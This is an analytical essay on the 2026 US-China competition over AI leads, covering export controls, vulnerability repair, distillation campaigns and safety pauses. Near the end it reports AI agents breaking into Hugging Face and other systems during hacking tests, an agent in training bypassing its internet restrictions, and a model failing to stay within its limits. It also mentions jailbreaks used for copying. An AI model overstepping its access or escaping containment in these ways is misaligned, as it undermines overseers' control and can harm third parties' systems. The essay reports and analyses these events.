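The Commerce Department's export control order on the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the most forceful government act. Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone, not just foreigners, according to Axios. The attempt to protect the American lead therefore stopped Americans from using the models too, at least for a time. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to qualified security staff.

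Much less is public about using Mythos Preview in attacks. Anthropic's announcements describe defensive work, but they also mention continuing discussions with American officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". Those discussions are not evidence that anyone has used it in an attack. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute about using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The day after the launch, a court in Washington allowed the blacklist to continue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing to Defend Against AI Cyberthreats* (2026).

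The blacklist made open military use of the model less likely in April, but secret use, use by another agency, and a later change of policy all remain possible. An agency that had placed exploits in Chinese systems would have good reason to keep quiet, since China would look for them if it found out. Public information can therefore show that the lead sped up defence, but it cannot rule out that someone also used the lead for attack.

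### Hurrying to defend

Anthropic seems to have hurried because its lead would soon end. It said it had to act at once because it expected similar models to spread, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared more large-scale AI attacks that same year. A company that expected to be the only one with such a model for five years could have worked through the flaws at a slower pace that maintainers could manage.

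Anthropic had other motives, since the project brought it publicity and future customers. More importantly, as a company it has no army and could not legally break into Chinese networks, so its choice of defence is weak evidence of what a government with those options would choose. The case supports the modest claim that a closing window can speed up defence as well as attack.

Repairing software flaws is a good use of a short lead because the repairs outlast it. Anthropic hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage, but that may be too optimistic. Programmers keep writing code with new flaws, and better models will find old flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

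A repair can even help attackers for a while. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that a published repair gives attackers a "complete blueprint" for an exploit, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. They can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet installed the new version. Anthropic's count of 629 repairs includes software whose users may still be running the old version, and those users get the lasting benefit only when they update.

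If enough of them do, the country gains some of the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, and the leader has less to fear from losing its lead.

### Can a rival tell defence from attack?

A rival may see the leader's preparations as a threat. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself can make another feel less safe, and the other's response may leave both worse off.

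The problem is especially bad here because searching for flaws is the first step in both repair and attack. Mythos Preview also builds exploits, which defenders use to check that a flaw is real. By November, Anthropic knew of no repair for more than 4,400 of the reported flaws in open-source software. Its public list hid the details of most entries to keep them from criminals. A Chinese official could reasonably see these flaws as a large collection of ways into Chinese computers, held by an American company that was talking to the US government about offensive capabilities. Anthropic's statement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" would not have reassured that official.

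Some defensive acts reveal more about a country's intentions than others. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the United States is preparing an attack, and then sees American engineers strengthening their country's power grid. The United States would do this whether it expected to be attacked or planned to attack and feared retaliation, so China's estimate stays at 30 per cent.

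Now suppose that American engineers publish repairs for software that China also uses. China thinks a peaceful government would allow this 80 per cent of the time, but one preparing an attack would allow it only 20 per cent of the time, because the repairs would remove flaws it could exploit. China's estimate of the chance that the United States is preparing an attack should then fall to about 10 per cent. Much of the work on open-source software after April 2026 consisted of published repairs like these, so it should have looked less threatening than secret work on military networks.

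This reassurance is limited because a government planning an attack could let companies publish thousands of repairs while keeping the ten best flaws for itself, and China would have no way to tell how many had been held back. The United States could reduce this suspicion by passing on every flaw its agencies find in shared software, but it would have to give up some of its spying, and China would still have to trust that the list was complete.

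## The copying campaigns of 2026 and the American response

Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview through their own research. During the same months, both Anthropic and the American government accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale. The alleged method was distillation, not theft of weights, but the accusations can still show how an AI leader behaves once it believes that rivals are copying it.

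### What the Americans alleged

Anthropic's first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together they had over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

On 23 April the White House science office made the same accusation. Its director, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign groups were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to extract abilities from American models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*.

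Anthropic says the largest campaign it had seen so far began the day before that memo and lasted until 5 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a single account need not look suspicious. 80,000 Hours later cited a much higher figure from Anthropic of more than 151 million messages from Alibaba in three months.

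On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names Alibaba and the three companies from February, as well as StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic had gone further in June, alleging that the government was complicit.

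Copying can apparently be very fast. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, to train its Kimi K3 model, which came out on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot was training on Fable 5's outputs within weeks of its release.

Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because the companies making them hold the account records. Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch.

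Copying is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market through which Chinese students, professors and programmers pay for American models that they are not allowed to use. Their requests pass through the same intermediaries as requests from companies that want training data.

### How China replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba, which was also accused, had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June.

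Chinese commentators were more outspoken. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. A centre at Fudan University read the White House memo as an effort to keep access to AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests.

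Kratsios and Anthropic both accept that distillation can be legitimate. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is about permission. Music publishers are suing Anthropic itself for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic says was fair use. The lawsuits make its charges against Alibaba easier to dismiss in China, though they do not make those charges false.

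*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models. If Chinese officials see distillation as normal competition, they will probably see American measures against it as an attempt to hold China back.

### Why distillation is an imperfect test

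A distilled model is an imperfect copy, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would perform as well as the original. Kratsios wrote that foreign companies cannot reproduce the full performance of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. ASIS International quotes him as writing that they can release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Kimi K3 fits this description, since it finished a simulated network attack but was far behind at developing exploits.

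The leader also has more control over when distillation starts, because it can keep a model private. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February, all against models that anyone could use. The company had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. A leader that expects distillation therefore has more reason to delay releasing its best model than one that expects its weights to be stolen.

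The leads of 2026 were not large enough to decide a war either. A few months' advantage at writing software does not let a country disarm a nuclear power, although Anthropic's June letter warned, according to Kundu, that successful copying could become an existential threat to the United States. In the bargaining model, a shift in power that small gives the leader no reason to attack, even if copying is certain. American restraint in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do with a lead it thought could win a war.

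A theft of weights would be a better test. Representative Ro Khanna has written letters about weight theft, but few if any cases are publicly known, so most of the public evidence about AI leaders and copying comes from distillation.

### Making copying harder

American companies first tried to keep the copiers out by banning accounts and checking customers' identities, but the grey market adapted. Uren reports that its intermediaries supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and even recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person. The intermediaries often charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. They can afford this because they collect free trial credits, split one subscription among several users, and sell records of customers' conversations to companies that train models, so a Chinese developer can buy Claude's answers without querying Claude itself.

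The second approach was to make the answers less useful for training. Copiers especially want a model's reasoning, the written steps it takes towards an answer, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. The three agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' responses subtly. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the methods, such as showing less reasoning or secretly sending a suspect's questions to a weaker model.

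These methods can also hurt honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 900 copiers and nearly 10,000 honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why. A company that wants to keep its customers will probably use such measures cautiously.

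The government did less than its language suggested. In the April memo, it promised to share intelligence with companies and explore ways to hold copiers accountable, but The Next Web noted that the memo imposed no sanctions. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require assessments of copying attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June the administration was reportedly about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but Uren writes that it held back to avoid a worse dispute with Beijing.

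IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the government should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A company needs chips to train on what it copies, so a chip shortage limits how much it can gain from distillation.

The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were much tougher than the April memo. The Commerce Department imposed them two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, but Kundu reports that officials were worried about hostile countries using the models, not about copying. Uren thinks the controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation too, though only because nobody could use the models while the controls were in force. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June.

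### Did anyone release a model sooner?

All of these measures are meant to make the American lead last longer. None involved releasing or using a model early because its owner expected copying.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) warns that if Chinese developers are level or only slightly behind, companies in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release products without careful safety tests. It gives no example of a company that did so. The prediction is plausible, but it applies to any close race, including one in which the rival has copied nothing.

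An early release would also be hard to attribute to copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with China, so each has reasons to release a model quickly even if no Chinese company can copy it. A company might say that it feared China when it really wanted to beat an American competitor. Intelligence agencies may also use models early without telling anyone.

Hurrying can make sense when a rival's copy will arrive on the same date however fast a company sells, as in the earlier example of the company that buys a second production line to sell machines before a rival copies them. But an AI company that releases a model early also lets rivals distil it early, so an early release makes sense only if the early customers are worth more than the lead time the company loses.

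### "Every month counts"

Some officials argued for speed, though companies may not have acted on their advice. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that with China so close behind, "every month counts". President Trump took a similar position in September, when he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

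Sacks's argument supports security as much as speed. If distillation explains most of the difference between China's actual lag of 6.5 months and the 13 months that its computing power would imply, stopping distillation could eventually add several months to the American lead without anyone working faster. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks was pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad while he was telling people to hurry. Selling a rival the chips it needs to catch up makes little sense if every month counts.

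Anthropic's *2028* makes a different case for urgency. It describes two ways the competition might look in that year:

- In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.
- In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

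Anthropic says the "window of opportunity" to secure the larger lead may soon close. This is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, but mostly on governments to hold China back through chip controls and measures against distillation. The paper also calls for democracies to adopt AI faster, which means using the lead sooner. Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this, since the same policies would protect it from cheaper competitors.

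The paper's more worrying prediction is that a government will be able to field a new AI capability for military use "in weeks, not years". If that is right, even a lead of a few months would leave plenty of time to use the capability in war, which would greatly weaken the argument that military technology spreads too slowly for a short lead to matter.

Anthropic expects the large lead in the first scenario to deter aggression. But the bargaining model suggests that a rival that expects to fall further behind each year, and can no longer catch up by copying, may act before the gap grows. To hold back, China would have to believe that the United States will not use a two-year lead against it.

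### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, which is evidence that expecting to be copied does not always make a leader rush.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

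OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. It announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

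The companies paused because they were losing control of their own systems, not because they had become less worried about China. The pauses show that fear of being copied does not always outweigh other dangers, although the companies might have paused for longer without Chinese competition. The summer pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run.

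Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a much longer delay, "an extra year or two", in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He argued for slowing AI development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. But Anthropic committed only to admitting the outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators may find a reason to slow down, but admitting them does not by itself slow development. A company can support a slowdown in principle and still keep going until its competitors agree to one.

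### Spending a lead on safety

A lead gives a developer time to work on safety. A developer that is a year ahead can test a model for six months, fix the problems it finds, and still release the model before a rival has anything as good.

Copying shrinks the lead that the United States could use for safety work. Six months of such work would leave it seven months ahead if China starts 13 months behind, but only about two weeks ahead if China starts 6.5 months behind. This comparison applies to a pause in training, during which Chinese companies can keep copying models that are already public. It overstates the lead lost by delaying the release of a finished model, because rivals cannot distil that model while it stays private.

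A theft of weights can use up the reserve even if the developer releases nothing. The table shows the chance that nobody has stolen a finished model by the end of its safety work, using the same invented theft risks as before. It does not account for the rival's own research.

| Length of safety work | Theft risk of 5% a month | Theft risk of 15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 61% |
| 6 months | 74% | 38% |
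| 12 months | 54% | 14% |

At a 5 per cent monthly risk of theft, three months of testing is a reasonable use of the lead. If spies take the model afterwards, the developer at least knows what the model can do and can warn the people it might be used against. A year of testing is harder to defend at that rate, because there is a nearly even chance that a thief gets the model before the work is finished, in which case the developer's caution would protect people only from the developer's own copy.

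A leader in that position could skip the tests, but it would then risk causing an accident itself, on top of the risk from the thief. It could also do the most useful tests first, or improve its security so that it has time for more of them. Cutting the theft risk from 15 to 5 per cent a month nearly doubles the chance of getting through six months of testing without a theft. Spending on security for the weights can therefore give the leader more time for safety work as well as protect its lead.

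Amodei's year or two is much longer than the American lead of about six months. By Gan's calculation, even a one-year halt would let a rival six months behind catch up. The United States could stop alone for that long and stay ahead only if it had a lead like the one in Anthropic's first scenario. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too.

A slowdown that both countries kept to would not depend on the size of the American lead. The two countries would still have to agree on whether Chinese companies could keep training on the outputs of American models that were already public. If the companies could, the gap would keep closing, and American officials who think every month counts would have a reason to end the slowdown.
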